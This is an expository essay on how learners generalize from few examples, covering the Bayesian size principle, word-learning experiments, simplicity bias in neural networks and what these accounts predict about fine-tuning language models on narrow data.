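There are 10 multiples of ten and 50 even numbers from 1 to 100. A learner who sees only the number 60 should raise the odds of "multiples of ten" against "even numbers" by a factor of 50/10, or 5. After 10, 30, 60 and 80, the factor is 5^4, or 625. All four examples are consistent with "even numbers", but if the program accepted every even number, four random ones would be very unlikely to all end in zero.

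The derivation depends on how the examples arose. Under strong sampling, which Tenenbaum assumed, someone draws them from within the concept. Under weak sampling, someone picks numbers without regard to the concept and then learns which ones belong. If we pick a number between 1 and 100 at random, the probability of getting 60 is 1/100, and the program accepts it under either hypothesis. The likelihood is therefore 1/100 under both, and the ratio stays at 1 however many such examples we see. A learner can then only rule hypotheses out. A rejected 44 would eliminate "even numbers", but accepted numbers that fit both hypotheses can't separate them.

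The table compares the two assumptions for a learner who considers only three hypotheses and starts with equal confidence in each.

| Assumption and examples | Multiples of ten | Multiples of five | Even numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong sampling, after 60 | 58.8% | 29.4% | 11.8% |
| Strong sampling, after 10, 30, 60 and 80 | 94.0% | 5.9% | 0.15% |
| Weak sampling, after one or all four | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

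Only "multiples of five" includes 55, so the probability that the program accepts 55 falls from 29.4% to 5.9% under strong sampling and stays at a third under weak sampling.

The size principle also explains why some examples lead to a rule and others to a gradual fall-off. For 60, 80, 10 and 30, the smallest plausible hypothesis is half the size of the next smallest, so it soon dominates. For 16, 23, 19 and 20, the smallest interval, "16 to 23", contains 8 numbers, while "15 to 24" contains 10. Four examples favour the smaller interval by only (10/8)^4, or about 2.4 to one, and many other intervals are almost as good. The learner averages over all of them, so the result tapers off at the edges as Shepard's curve does.

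On its own, however, the principle would prevent any generalization. The smallest set that fits 10, 30, 60 and 80 contains only those four numbers, and its likelihood is about 39 times (2.5^4) that of "multiples of ten". Xu and Tenenbaum point out in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (2007) that a learner who gave equal priors to all possible sets would always prefer the one that merely lists the examples. To generalize, the learner needs a prior that makes such lists improbable enough to outweigh their higher likelihood.

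Tenenbaum's full model accounted for 91% of the variation in the average ratings. A version without the size principle accounted for 74%, mainly because its predictions didn't sharpen with more examples. A version that always chose the smallest fitting hypothesis, without averaging, accounted for 47%. The comparison is persuasive evidence that the model needs both the size principle and averaging. It is weaker evidence for the particular prior, since Tenenbaum chose the hypotheses with human judgments in mind, adjusted two parameters, and had data from only eight people.

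Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, used the same ratings to test a different prior. For each set of examples, a language model proposed up to 100 hypotheses in English, and Bayes' rule then weighted them. With a prior tuned on other human ratings, the predictions came very close to people's judgments. They became much worse when the hypotheses were pieces of Python code. This bears on the dispute about description length, because it suggests that people's preferences among number concepts follow how naturally English expresses them better than how naturally a programming language does. (Language models that play the game themselves rely more on mathematical rules than people do, as Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) found.)

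### One Dalmatian or three

A child who hears someone call a passing Dalmatian a "fep" faces the same problem, because the word might mean Dalmatian, dog or animal. Three more Dalmatians called "feps" would still fit all three meanings, but Xu and Tenenbaum predicted that people would become much more confident that the word means Dalmatian. They described this inference as noticing a "suspicious coincidence".

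Suppose a learner starts with odds of ten to one that a new word means "dog" rather than "Dalmatian", because words for things usually name categories at that level. If the learner treats dogs as a category four times the size of Dalmatians, each Dalmatian example shifts the odds towards "Dalmatian" by a factor of four. After one example, the odds are still 10 to 4 in favour of "dog", but after three they are more than six to one in favour of "Dalmatian".

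In the first experiment, 22 students helped a puppet that spoke another language find objects it wanted. They saw one or three photographs labelled with a word in that language, then chose from 24 others. The objects were animals, vegetables and vehicles, and each had close matches (other Dalmatians), matches from the same everyday category (other dogs) and matches from the same broad category (other animals). Two further experiments gave 3- and 4-year-olds a similar task with toys. In one, children chose freely and often picked only a few toys. In the other, the experimenter held up ten toys one at a time and asked 36 new children about each. The table shows how often the adults and these 36 children extended the word, averaged over the three kinds of object.

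| Examples | Adults: everyday category | Adults: broad category | Children: everyday category | Children: broad category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 76% | 9% | 40% | 17% |
| Three of one narrow type | 16% | 1% | 6% | 0% |
| Three from one everyday category | 91% | 4% | 75% | 8% |
| Three from one broad category | 91% | 87% | 88% | 62% |

People nearly always extended the word to close matches, whether they had seen one object or three of a narrow type. Adults also chose other dogs, peppers and trucks 76% of the time after seeing one object, but 16% of the time after seeing three of a narrow type. Seeing three varied examples made them more likely to choose these than seeing one object did.

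The results are hard to explain if learners only eliminate meanings, since a second and third Dalmatian eliminate no meanings that the first didn't. Simple association doesn't easily explain them either, because the word occurs with both Dalmatian features and dog features every time. The last experiment also ruled out mere repetition as the explanation. One group of children heard the name three times for the same toy, and the other heard it once for each of three toys. Only the second group narrowed the word's meaning, so the children were apparently counting objects, not just how often they heard the name.

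### A dispute about presentation

Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011) proposed that the effect came from memory and attention. When three Dalmatians are side by side, people can compare them, notice the shared spots and remember them in detail. In everyday life, a learner usually meets examples one at a time. The team therefore repeated the adult experiment in two ways. When 19 people saw all the examples on the screen together, they extended the word to the everyday category 48% of the time after one example and 11% after three close matches. When 20 other people saw the pictures one at a time, for a second each, the effect reversed, with rates of 31% after one example and 53% after three. A further experiment with up to six examples in sequence also failed to produce the narrowing, although more examples should strengthen it if the size principle is right.

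Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, noticed that the two teams had also ordered their trials differently. Xu and Tenenbaum's adults saw the single examples first, while people in the sequential experiments by Spencer and colleagues first saw the sets of three close matches. Lewis and Frank ran 12 online experiments with 50 people each, varying the timing, the order and two other design details. The table gives the size of the narrowing in standard deviations. A positive number means people used the word more narrowly after three examples than after one.

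| | Single examples first | Sets of three first |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures shown together | 1.10 to 1.27 | −0.04 to 0.02 |
| Pictures shown in sequence | 1.24 to 1.43 | −0.43 to −0.18 |

The order made a large difference, but the timing made none when the single examples came first. Lewis and Frank suggest that people who have already seen three chili peppers treat the next one as a fourth example, so they read the new word narrowly too. Results in the supplement to the 2011 paper support this explanation. When Spencer and colleagues showed the pictures together but put the sets of three first, people extended the word from a single example only 25% and 16% of the time, compared with 48% in the main experiment.

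This explanation has two gaps. First, the single pepper usually had a different name from the earlier three, which should have led people to expect a new meaning, so Lewis and Frank have to assume that people paid little attention to the names. Second, the explanation doesn't fully account for the modest reversal in the lower right of the table. Lewis and Frank suggest that seeing the pictures in sequence made the task feel more complex and so left people less certain, but they call this highly speculative.

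Jenkins, Samuelson and colleagues defended the memory account in *Learning Words in Space and Time* with a simulation of interacting groups of neurons. The simulation fitted the 2011 data better than a Bayesian model that could switch between strong and weak sampling. But that Bayesian model counted only the examples of the current word, so the comparison didn't test whether people carry examples over from earlier trials.

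The effect is more seriously limited when the examples are spread over separate situations. In *The Learning of Subordinate Word Meanings*, Wang, Gleitman and Trueswell had adults work out what words meant from a series of different situations. After three Dalmatians, the adults still mostly took the word to mean "dog", and five Dalmatians didn't change this. In *Being Suspicious of Suspicious Coincidences*, Wang and Trueswell (2019) found that some young children did reach the narrow meaning across situations when an adult added "It's a kind of dog." They suggest that people carry forward a guessed meaning from one situation to the next, not a collection of examples. A learner who keeps only the guess "dog" would not notice that every example was a Dalmatian, because each new one fits the guess.

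So the evidence for the size principle is good when people can take in the examples as a set, even over several seconds, but weak when they have to put the set together from memory.

### Examples that someone chose

The size principle should also weaken when a learner has reason to think the examples weren't drawn from the concept. Suppose a learner sees one Dalmatian called a "fep", then picks out two more Dalmatians and asks whether they are feps too. The answer is yes whether "fep" means Dalmatian or dog, and the learner's own choice explains why all three are Dalmatians. In two earlier sets of experiments that Lewis and Frank summarize, people narrowed the word's meaning only when an informative teacher had chosen the examples.

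Even infants seem to make a version of this distinction. In a 2010 study by Hyowon Gweon and colleagues, an experimenter took three blue balls from a transparent box and squeezed each one to make it squeak. The infants then got a yellow ball. They were more likely to squeeze it if the box held mostly blue balls than if it held mostly yellow ones. If only a quarter of the balls are blue, three balls drawn at random will all be blue less than 2% of the time. An experimenter who takes three blue balls from such a box is probably picking them on purpose, perhaps because the yellow ones don't squeak. If the box is mostly blue, the experimenter could easily have drawn three blue balls at random, so the draw gives little reason to think the yellow ones are different.

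A teacher does more than draw at random from the concept. Someone who wants to convey "even numbers" would hardly choose 60, which could also suggest multiples of ten, when 44 is available. Patrick Shafto, Noah Goodman and others have put this into a formula, in which a teacher chooses an example x in proportion to how strongly it would lead a learner to the right hypothesis:

P(teacher chooses x | h) ∝ P(learner believes h | x)

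Given the three hypotheses in the earlier table, a learner who assumes random draws would be certain of "even numbers" after seeing 44, but would give it a probability of only 11.8% after seeing 60. A teacher of even numbers therefore mostly chooses numbers like 44, and chooses 60 only one time in 350. A teacher of multiples of five prefers numbers like 55 and chooses 60 one time in 44. A teacher of multiples of ten has no clearer example than 60 and chooses it one time in ten.

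If the learner knows that a teacher chose 60 as the example, the odds of "multiples of ten" against "even numbers" rise by a factor of 35, compared with 5 for a random draw. The learner's confidence in "multiples of ten" reaches 80% after this single example, instead of 59%. The calculation assumes that the teacher knows both the concept and the alternatives the learner is considering. If the teacher were careless or ignorant, the same inference would make the learner overconfident.

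Learners can also infer something from what a teacher leaves out. In 2011 Elizabeth Bonawitz and colleagues gave preschoolers a toy with several hidden functions. Some children watched an adult demonstrate one function, and others saw the adult seem to set it off by accident. The children who saw the demonstration played with the toy for less time and discovered fewer of its other functions. They wrongly concluded that the toy did nothing else, but the inference was reasonable because a helpful adult who knew of other functions would probably have demonstrated those too.

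### Varied examples support wider conclusions

People extend properties as well as words from examples to new cases. *On Semantic Cognition, Inductive Generalization, and Language Models* (Misra, 2021) gives a typical problem from research on category-based induction, in which someone learns that robins have "T9 hormones" and must judge whether all birds have them. The hormone is fictitious, so people can't recall the answer. Daniel Osherson and colleagues used problems like this in 1990 to find out what makes such inferences convincing.

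Osherson and colleagues found that people are more convinced that all mammals have some property if they learn that hippopotamuses and hamsters have it than if they learn that hippopotamuses and rhinoceroses do. They explained this effect of premise diversity by coverage. To calculate coverage, we take each category member's similarity to the premise it most resembles, then average over all members.

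Suppose "birds" contains only robins, sparrows, ducks and penguins. If the premises are about robins and sparrows, those two get a similarity of 1, while ducks might get 0.4 and penguins 0.2, so coverage is 0.65. If the premises are about robins and penguins, those two get 1, while sparrows might get 0.9 and ducks 0.5, so coverage is 0.85.

The size principle also predicts a diversity effect, but for a different reason. Suppose the gardener's seeds sprout at 19, 20 and 21 degrees. The smallest range that fits is 2 degrees wide, and under strong sampling the three examples favour it over a range 8 degrees wider by (10/2)^3, or 125 to one. If the seeds sprout at 10, 20 and 30 degrees instead, the smallest range is 20 degrees wide, and its advantage over one 8 degrees wider is only (28/20)^3, or 2.7 to one. So only examples that lie close together count as evidence that the range is small.

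The two accounts disagree about what happens when someone adds another similar example. Adding a bird to the premises can never reduce the coverage of "birds", because each member keeps the best match it already had, whereas under the size principle a third Dalmatian makes the wider meaning less probable. The word-learning experiments support the size principle, since people used the word more narrowly after seeing three Dalmatians than after seeing one. But in the 1990 experiments, people generally found an argument stronger when it had an additional premise from the same category. This may be because people in the word-learning task assume the puppet is showing them typical feps, while a list of animals with a certain hormone might only reflect which animals a biologist happened to test. Such a list is closer to weak sampling, where similar premises are no evidence against a wide conclusion.

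The conclusion also depends on the property. Misra notes that people may extend a biological property from robins to swans, because both are birds, but a behavioural one from hawks to tigers, because both hunt. The number and variety of examples could be the same in both cases, so people must be relying on what they already believe about how traits such as hormones and hunting habits are distributed among animals.

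### Learning which hypotheses to expect

Goodman called such beliefs overhypotheses, and he illustrated them with bags of marbles. Suppose someone opens several bags and finds that one contains only black marbles, another only white ones, and so on. These bags suggest that each bag has only one colour, though not which colour a new bag will have. A single black marble from a new bag would then be enough to predict that the rest of that bag is black.

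Suppose a learner considers two overhypotheses. Under the first, every bag contains a single colour, black or white with equal probability. Under the second, every bag contains an even mixture of the two. If the first five marbles from a bag are all black, the probability of that draw is 1/2 under the first overhypothesis and 1/32 under the second, so the odds shift by a factor of 16 towards single-colour bags. Five white marbles from the next bag shift the odds by another factor of 16. After four bags that each yield five marbles of one colour, the total factor is 16^4, or 65,536.

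Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007) developed a model that learns in this way at several levels at once. It allows for every degree of mixture between the two extremes. One number, β, gives the overall proportion of black marbles, and another, α, describes how mixed the individual bags tend to be. After one black marble from a new bag, the probability that the next is also black is

(1 + αβ) / (1 + α)

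When β is one half, this is 95% if α is 0.1 and 55% if α is 10. The learner uses Bayes' rule to estimate α and β from earlier bags, so the prior at one level is itself inferred at the level above.

Kemp and colleagues show that, depending on the task and the data, general knowledge about bags can come before knowledge of individual bags. This can happen because every bag provides evidence about bags in general, but only a bag's own marbles reveal its colour. In the two-way example above, a pair of matching marbles from one bag favours the single-colour overhypothesis by only two to one, but matching pairs from twenty bags together favour it by 2^20, or about a million to one.

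The best-known case in children is the shape bias. Xu and Tenenbaum cite a 1988 experiment in which 2-year-olds who had learned a name for an object extended it to things of the same shape rather than things that matched in size, colour or texture. In the marble example, each word is a bag, the objects it names are the marbles, and shape takes the place of colour. A child who knows that balls, cups and spoons each have a characteristic shape can infer that the next word will also name things of one shape, and can then learn it from one example.

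If the shape bias is an overhypothesis, experience should be able to create it. In 2002 Linda Smith and colleagues taught 17-month-olds names for four made-up categories over seven weeks. Objects with the same name shared a shape but differed in colour, size and texture. The children then extended names for completely new objects by shape, which most children don't reliably do at that age. They also learned names for objects outside the laboratory faster than untrained children. Kemp and colleagues' model also learns to extend new names by shape from a similar set of examples, with four categories and two objects in each.

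Xu and Tenenbaum suspect that the preference for everyday categories has a similar origin. After a single example, adults extended the word to other dogs or peppers 76% of the time, compared with 31% and 40% in the two groups of children. Adults may have learned from years of conversation that new nouns usually name everyday categories. If so, adults and children drew different conclusions from the same object because the adults already knew more words.

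A learner can acquire only part of its prior this way. Kemp and colleagues gave their model shape, colour, texture and size as separate features, so it only had to learn which ones mattered. If grueness had also been a feature, bags of green marbles examined before Goodman's date t would have supported it as strongly as colour.

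## What makes a neural network prefer one fitting hypothesis to another?

A neural network starts with raw inputs, such as pixels or tokens, and a large number of weights, whereas Kemp and colleagues' model starts with a ready-made list of features. Many different settings of the network's weights fit any small data set. Its inductive bias comes from whatever leads training to one of these settings rather than another. The main influences are the architecture (how the units connect and what each one computes), the initial weights, and the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights).

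A network with two weights can show how each of these matters. It multiplies its first input by w₁ and its second by w₂, then adds the results. The training set is a single example with inputs of 1 and 2 and a correct output of 5, so any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit perfectly. Gradient descent, the standard optimizer, changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. Here w₂ has twice the effect of w₁, so w₂ moves twice as far at every step. The last column shows each trained network's prediction for new inputs of 1 and 0.

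| Training | Final weights | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, starting from (0, 0) | (1, 2) | 1 |
| Gradient descent, starting from (3, 0) | (3.4, 0.8) | 3.4 |
| An optimizer that changes only the weight with the larger effect, starting from (0, 0) | (0, 2.5) | 0 |
| An architecture without the second input | w₁ = 5 | 5 |

For linear networks like this one, we can describe the bias of gradient descent exactly. If it starts from zero, it ends at the fitting solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. Larger networks are harder to analyse, but researchers can change one part and observe the effect. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this with transformers, the architecture behind most language models. They replaced the transformer's fixed nonlinear curves with curves tuned to one task, then froze the new curves and trained new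 networks from scratch with them.

A small change in architecture can alter which of the solutions that fit the training data a network finds. On nested arithmetic, a standard transformer fitted its training examples perfectly but made mistakes on new ones, while a version with an architecture tuned for the task got the new ones right. Most of the tuned architectures helped only on the task they were tuned for or a closely related one, and many did worse than a standard transformer on other tasks.

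### Why simple functions take up more room

Many researchers think that the usual architectures have a simplicity bias, a tendency to learn simple functions among those that fit the data. The argument begins with the fact that many settings of the weights compute the same function. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. If it computes function A whenever 100 particular weights have the right values, the other 900 are free, and 2^900 settings compute A. If function B needs 150 weights to have the right values, only 2^850 settings compute it. A random setting is then 2^50 (about a million billion) times as likely to compute A as B.

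Simple functions leave more weights free. Suppose a function needs only 10 units in each layer, and the network has 1,000. In each layer, the 10 useful units need the right values for their 10 × 1,000 incoming weights, most of which must be zero so that the other units don't affect them. The layer's remaining 990,000 weights can take almost any value, because they feed only units that don't affect the output.

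Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, turned this idea into a theorem for networks whose weights can vary continuously. Exact zeros have no volume in that case, so they had to show that the function survives small changes to every weight. They considered a learner that picks at random from all the weight settings that fit n examples. If a network of width w and depth d comes close enough to the true function, then with high probability the larger network, of width W and depth D, makes errors on a fraction of new cases no greater than about

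(w × d × W × D) / n

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. With w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the numerator is 300,000, although the large network has about ten million weights. The learner makes no attempt to find a simple function. It generalizes because functions close to the small network's take up so much of the space.

Valiant's result about finite sets of rules is also related. Suppose a function takes up a 2^(−20) share of the weight settings. A learner that tried random settings until one fitted the data would need about a million guesses on average to hit that function, so the search is roughly like choosing among a million rules. A more complex function has a smaller share, so by Valiant's formula the learner needs more examples.

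Experiments support the premise that simple functions occupy larger shares of weight space. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) report that Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues found in 2019 that random weights produce some functions many orders of magnitude more often than others, and that a function's probability falls roughly exponentially as its complexity increases. When Chris Mingard and colleagues later weakened this bias by changing how they set up the networks, the networks generalized less well.

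### Random weights against gradient descent

The last step of the argument is that real training behaves somewhat like a random choice among the settings that fit the training data. Earlier tests of this gave conflicting results. Random sampling generalized worse than gradient descent in experiments with up to 32 training examples, but about as well in many experiments with much larger data sets. Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the difference, so they tried sizes in between.

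Their networks had between 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each +1 or −1, and learned to classify small images into ten categories. The team explored the weight settings with a method from statistical physics, because random guessing would have taken far too long to find one that fit the training data. The method is a random walk that steers away from combinations of training and test accuracy it has already visited often. The amount of steering needed for each combination gives an estimate of how many settings produce it. The table shows the range of test accuracy across three architectures and two sets of images.

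| Training images | Typical random setting that fits | Gradient descent | Advantage of gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5–33.4% | 53.6–61.2% | 21.2–30.2 points |
| 300 | 61.5–70.5% | 72.8–84.1% | 8.3–16.6 points |
| 600 | 65.6–77.1% | 71.0–89.0% | 5.4–13.5 points |

With three images per category, a typical fitting network was right about 30% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Architecture alone therefore provides a useful bias. Gradient descent added at least as much again, so the optimizer clearly matters when examples are few. Its advantage shrank with more data in most cases, although in one of the six it grew from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600 images. The experiment doesn't show whether the gap would close completely, or how large it would be in a modern language model. It also tested the networks only on images like those in the training set.

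### Short programs as an ideal

In the example with 1,000 weights, function A's share of the settings is 2^(−100). The description-length prior 2^(−K_L(h)) gives the same value to a hypothesis that takes 100 bits to describe. The architecture here plays the role of the language L. Ray Solomonoff proposed an idealized version of this prior in 1964. If we choose every bit of a program by tossing a coin, we produce a given n-bit program with probability 2^(−n). Solomonoff's method combines the predictions of all possible programs, weighting each program by that probability.

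Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, explain what these weights guarantee. Because the mixture includes every program, it gives any sequence of outcomes at least 2^(−L) times the probability that a given L-bit program does. Its total loss is therefore at most L bits higher than that program's. If a 50-bit program predicts the data well, the mixture's total loss is at most 50 bits higher, however long the sequence. No computer can run the method exactly, because no general procedure can determine which programs will eventually produce an output.

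### Does simplicity explain why networks predict well?

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, accept that training may favour certain functions but argue that calling those functions simple doesn't explain why they predict well. Classical learning theory gives guarantees for small classes of rules, whether or not the individual rules are simple. Valiant's formula, for instance, includes the number of rules in the class but not their length.

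In an example from Ebtekar and colleagues, a learner works with the numbers 0 to 18, in arithmetic that wraps around after 18, and sees that an unknown rule sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The rules x and x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 both fit, but the first sends 0 to 0 and the second sends 0 to 9. The first rule belongs to the family ax + b and the second to the family x³ − 4x² + ax + b, each of which has 361 members. Classical theory gives no reason to start with one family rather than the other.

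The classical guarantees don't explain why modern networks succeed. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that networks that classify photographs well can also fit random labels almost perfectly, so the class of functions they can learn is large. Researchers therefore shifted attention from the class to the individual function. They now propose that training picks a simple function from the many that fit the data, and that simple functions tend to predict well. The classical theorems support a version of the second claim for classes of functions, but Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that supports it for individual functions. They think the word "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption about the world look like a familiar principle of method.

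The theorem by Madhow and Wang does not remove this difficulty, because it assumes that a small network comes close to the truth. Sterkenburg and colleagues object to defending this assumption on the grounds that the world is simple, because the main evidence for that is the success of machine learning, which the assumption is meant to explain. They find it more promising to consider how people collect and standardize data, since this may create simple patterns, or to defend the assumption separately for each kind of task.

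To predict how a network will generalize, we need to know whether it favours simple functions and which measure of simplicity describes its preference. Whether simple functions are more likely to be true doesn't matter for this purpose. Choosing a measure is a serious problem because any function can be simple in some language. According to *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026), the lack of a clear definition of simplicity for the functions that networks compute is still a fundamental obstacle to using the idea in practice.

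### Simple for whom?

Ebtekar and colleagues agree that any prior counts as a preference for simplicity in some language, but they defend a nearly universal one. A learner with no bias can't predict anything. In the example above, 19^16 functions fit the three observations, and one in nineteen of them sends 0 to any given number. A learner also can't start with no bias and acquire a bias from earlier problems, because those don't determine what the next problem will be like. Evolution doesn't avoid this either. If the first creatures had followed rules drawn evenly from all possible functions, the survivors of three tests would do no better than chance on the fourth.

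Their solution is to measure a program's length relative to the information the learner already has. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but someone who has memorized the play needs only its title to reproduce it. A learner that favours programs that are short in this sense can do worse than another predictor only to the extent that the other predictor's code contains information about the data that the learner lacks. This guarantees that no method available to the learner would have done much better, though the learner may still be wrong.

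This claim is more modest than the one Sterkenburg and colleagues criticize, and it does not rely on the past success of simple theories. But it is less helpful for narrow data, because the bound limits the learner's total loss over a whole sequence. A learner can satisfy it and still answer the first question about cars using the wrong rule. The bound also applies to an ideal learner with unlimited computing power. Ebtekar and colleagues cite evidence that networks approximate such a learner, but say it is not yet known whether the bias in weight space extends to all short programs.

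### Shortcuts and the amount of data

Some experiments measure simplicity by how easily a network learns something. They grew out of research on shortcuts, features that are easy to use but unreliable. Around 2018 to 2020, researchers found that image networks relied heavily on texture where people rely on shape, and that networks could sort water birds from land birds using the background. The usual explanation was that training favors simple features. Later work refined this by showing that the favored feature depends on the amount of data.

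Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, compare features by the total number of bits needed to describe the training labels. For a model p and N examples, this is

total = L(p) + N × e(p)

where L(p) is the cost of describing the model and e(p) is the average cost per label of correcting its predictions. Suppose a network could classify digits by colour, with L = 50 bits and e = 0.40, or by shape, with L = 1,000 and e = 0.02. Colour gives the shorter total for small data sets, and shape gives the shorter total once N exceeds 950/0.38, or 2,500.

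To test this, the team trained networks to judge whether handwritten digits were above or below five. The digits' colour was easy to learn but unreliable as a clue. In some versions, each image also carried one of many small watermarks, which predicted the label very well but required a lot of memorization. The team estimated L for each feature by scrambling the others and measuring the extra loss a network incurred before learning the remaining one. By this measure, a feature was simple if a network could learn it from few examples.

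The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976, although real networks switched gradually. With more data, networks went from relying on colour to relying on shape. In the versions with watermarks, they later switched from shape to the watermarks, a cue that would fail on images from a new source. More data of the same kind can therefore make a network less reliable elsewhere.

This is good evidence that ease of learning predicts a network's choice, because the team measured how easy each feature was to learn separately before comparing them. The network switches features only if one predicts the training labels better than the other. The medical rule and the general rule predict the labels equally well on medical questions, so the choice between them would depend entirely on which is easier to learn to begin with.

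### Two rules for English questions

Linguists have long studied a case in which ordinary data barely distinguishes two rules. To turn "The man will leave" into a question, we move "will" to the front. A learner could conclude that English moves the first auxiliary verb in the sentence (a word-order rule) or the auxiliary of the main clause (a hierarchical rule). From "The man who can swim will leave", the word-order rule produces "Can the man who swim will leave?" and the hierarchical rule produces "Will the man who can swim leave?" Sentences that distinguish the two rules make up well under 1% of what children hear, yet by about age five children mostly follow the hierarchical rule.

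Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) recount in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument for Neural Language Models* that earlier networks trained to turn statements into questions failed to learn the hierarchical rule unless researchers built in a bias towards grammatical structure. Later networks did better when they learned by predicting text, trained for much longer, or received data with richer syntax or clues to meaning. However, most of these successes came from artificial data.

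Yang and colleagues trained networks from scratch on 10 to 100 million words. All but the largest training set consisted mostly of transcribed speech. They checked how often each network gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical counterpart, a test on which guessing would score 50%. Besides questions, they tested "binding" (in "The boy said the girl likes herself", the last word can't be "himself") and "islands" (we can't ask "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?"). They compared transformers with LSTMs, an older architecture that reads text one word at a time.

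| Test and architecture | 10 million words | 30 million | 50 million | 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, transformer | 55.0% | 53.3% | 54.1% | 51.9% |
| Questions, LSTM | 53.5% | 50.3% | 48.2% | 45.1% |
| Binding, transformer | 53.4% | 57.3% | 62.1% | 73.1% |
| Binding, LSTM | 51.2% | 51.7% | 59.7% | 75.9% |
| Islands, transformer | 67.9% | 78.9% | 76.2% | 81.5% |
| Islands, LSTM | 77.6% | 75.4% | 78.5% | 82.8% |

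More data helped with binding and islands but not with questions. Removing the rare sentences that directly distinguish the two question rules made almost no difference. A network that consistently followed the word-order rule would score close to zero, because that rule produces the ungrammatical sentences. Scores near 50% suggest that the networks had learned neither rule reliably and may have been responding to which words often occur together.

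GPT-2, which has the same architecture as the larger transformers here but was trained on 40 gigabytes of text, scored 78.7% on questions. The architecture can therefore support the hierarchical rule, but its bias toward that rule is too weak for a model to learn it from the amount of language a child hears. Yang and colleagues also tried strengthening the bias, but no single change helped with everything. For example, a transformer whose attention followed the grammatical structure of each sentence did better on questions and binding after 10 million words, but not on islands.

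### What pre-training changes

Almost all the networks so far began with random weights, but a fine-tuned language model begins with weights already trained on a large amount of text. In the two-weight example, this is like starting from (3, 0) instead of (0, 0). With the same training example and optimizer, that change moved the prediction for the new inputs from 1 to 3.4. Gradient descent moved to the fitting solution nearest its starting point, so the network kept part of what it had learned before.

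Marty and colleagues suggest a way to describe this in bits. If pre-training has already taught a network to recognize shapes, a rule based on shape needs much less additional description. Shortening that description in the earlier example from 1,000 bits to 100 would move the switching point from 2,500 images to about 130. They did not test this, because they trained their networks from scratch. Ebtekar and colleagues similarly suggest that the weights of a pre-trained model can count as information the learner already has. On both accounts, fine-tuning starts from a learned prior, much as Kemp and colleagues' learner brought beliefs about earlier bags of marbles to a new one.

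Griffiths and colleagues also conclude that pre-trained networks can have entirely different inductive biases from networks trained from scratch. Some of their evidence comes from meta-learning, which trains a network on many small learning problems before giving it a new one. A network trained this way could learn the rules of an artificial language from a few examples, a task that had seemed to require built-in symbols.

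The effect of pre-training depends on what the earlier data contained. When Yang and colleagues trained a network on strings of matching brackets before English, and also made it focus on nearby words early in training, it did better on tests of syntactic islands but not consistently better on the other tests. GPT-2 had seen far more text than the small networks, yet it scored only 43.6% on a test of when "want to" can become "wanna", a form that is rare in writing. Transformers trained on 100 million words, including a large share of speech, scored 92.1%.

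Experiments on untrained networks are an uncertain guide to how a fine-tuned assistant will generalize, because a pre-trained model can already distinguish medical questions from other questions and sound advice from unsound advice. Both "err on all medical questions" and "give bad advice on anything" may therefore be easy for it to learn, and the rule that is shorter in English is not necessarily the easier one. Developers can also deliberately change how easy each rule is to learn, for example by training the model on further documents before the narrow examples.

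### When training runs disagree

Two training runs with the same data, architecture and optimizer usually still differ in their random seed, which sets details such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. In 2019 Tom McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned the pre-trained language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test sentences. But accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on pairs like "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second. Some runs had apparently learned to treat shared words as enough to show that one sentence follows from another, which the ordinary test could not detect.

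Later results suggest that variation between seeds indicates how well a network's biases suit the task. Teney and colleagues found that standard transformers varied greatly between seeds on some small tasks, and that tuning the architecture to those tasks largely removed the variation. They interpret large differences between seeds as a sign that the examples and the network's biases together do not determine the answer. In the grammar experiments, transformers trained on 100 million words of Wikipedia, which contains very few examples of "wanna", had "wanna" scores with a standard deviation of 23 points across three seeds. A single fine-tuning run may therefore show only one of several generalizations that the same network could have learned from its data.

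## What do these accounts predict about fine-tuning?

Most of the accounts of generalization come from philosophers and psychologists who weren't thinking about fine-tuned language models, so we have to work out what each account implies for a model trained on narrow data. Where we name no source for a prediction, it is our extrapolation and not a claim by the account's proponents.

### What the training questions can show

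A training example consists of a question x and a response y. A hypothesis h could in principle explain both, and the probability of the pair would be

P(x, y | h) = P(x | h) × P(y | x, h)

The usual fine-tuning loss measures only the second factor, how well a generalization predicts the training data. "Err on all medical questions" and "give bad advice on anything" predict bad medical answers equally well, so no number of such answers changes the odds between them.

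Counting the questions as evidence would change this. Suppose a learner assumes that the questions are drawn at random from those the speaker answers badly, and that one in twenty of the questions people ask an assistant is medical. By the size principle, each medical question is then twenty times as probable under the medical rule as under the general rule. Even if the learner starts with odds of a million to one for the general rule, five examples shift the odds to about three to one for the medical rule, since 20^5 is 3.2 million.

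The closest published argument is about learning grammar. *Sampling Assumptions Affect Use of Indirect Negative Evidence in Language Learning* (Hsu and Griffiths, 2016) compares two kinds of learner. One only learns to label sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, so it learns nothing from a sentence's absence and needs examples marked as ungrammatical. The other models which sentences speakers produce, so it can infer that a missing sentence is probably ungrammatical.

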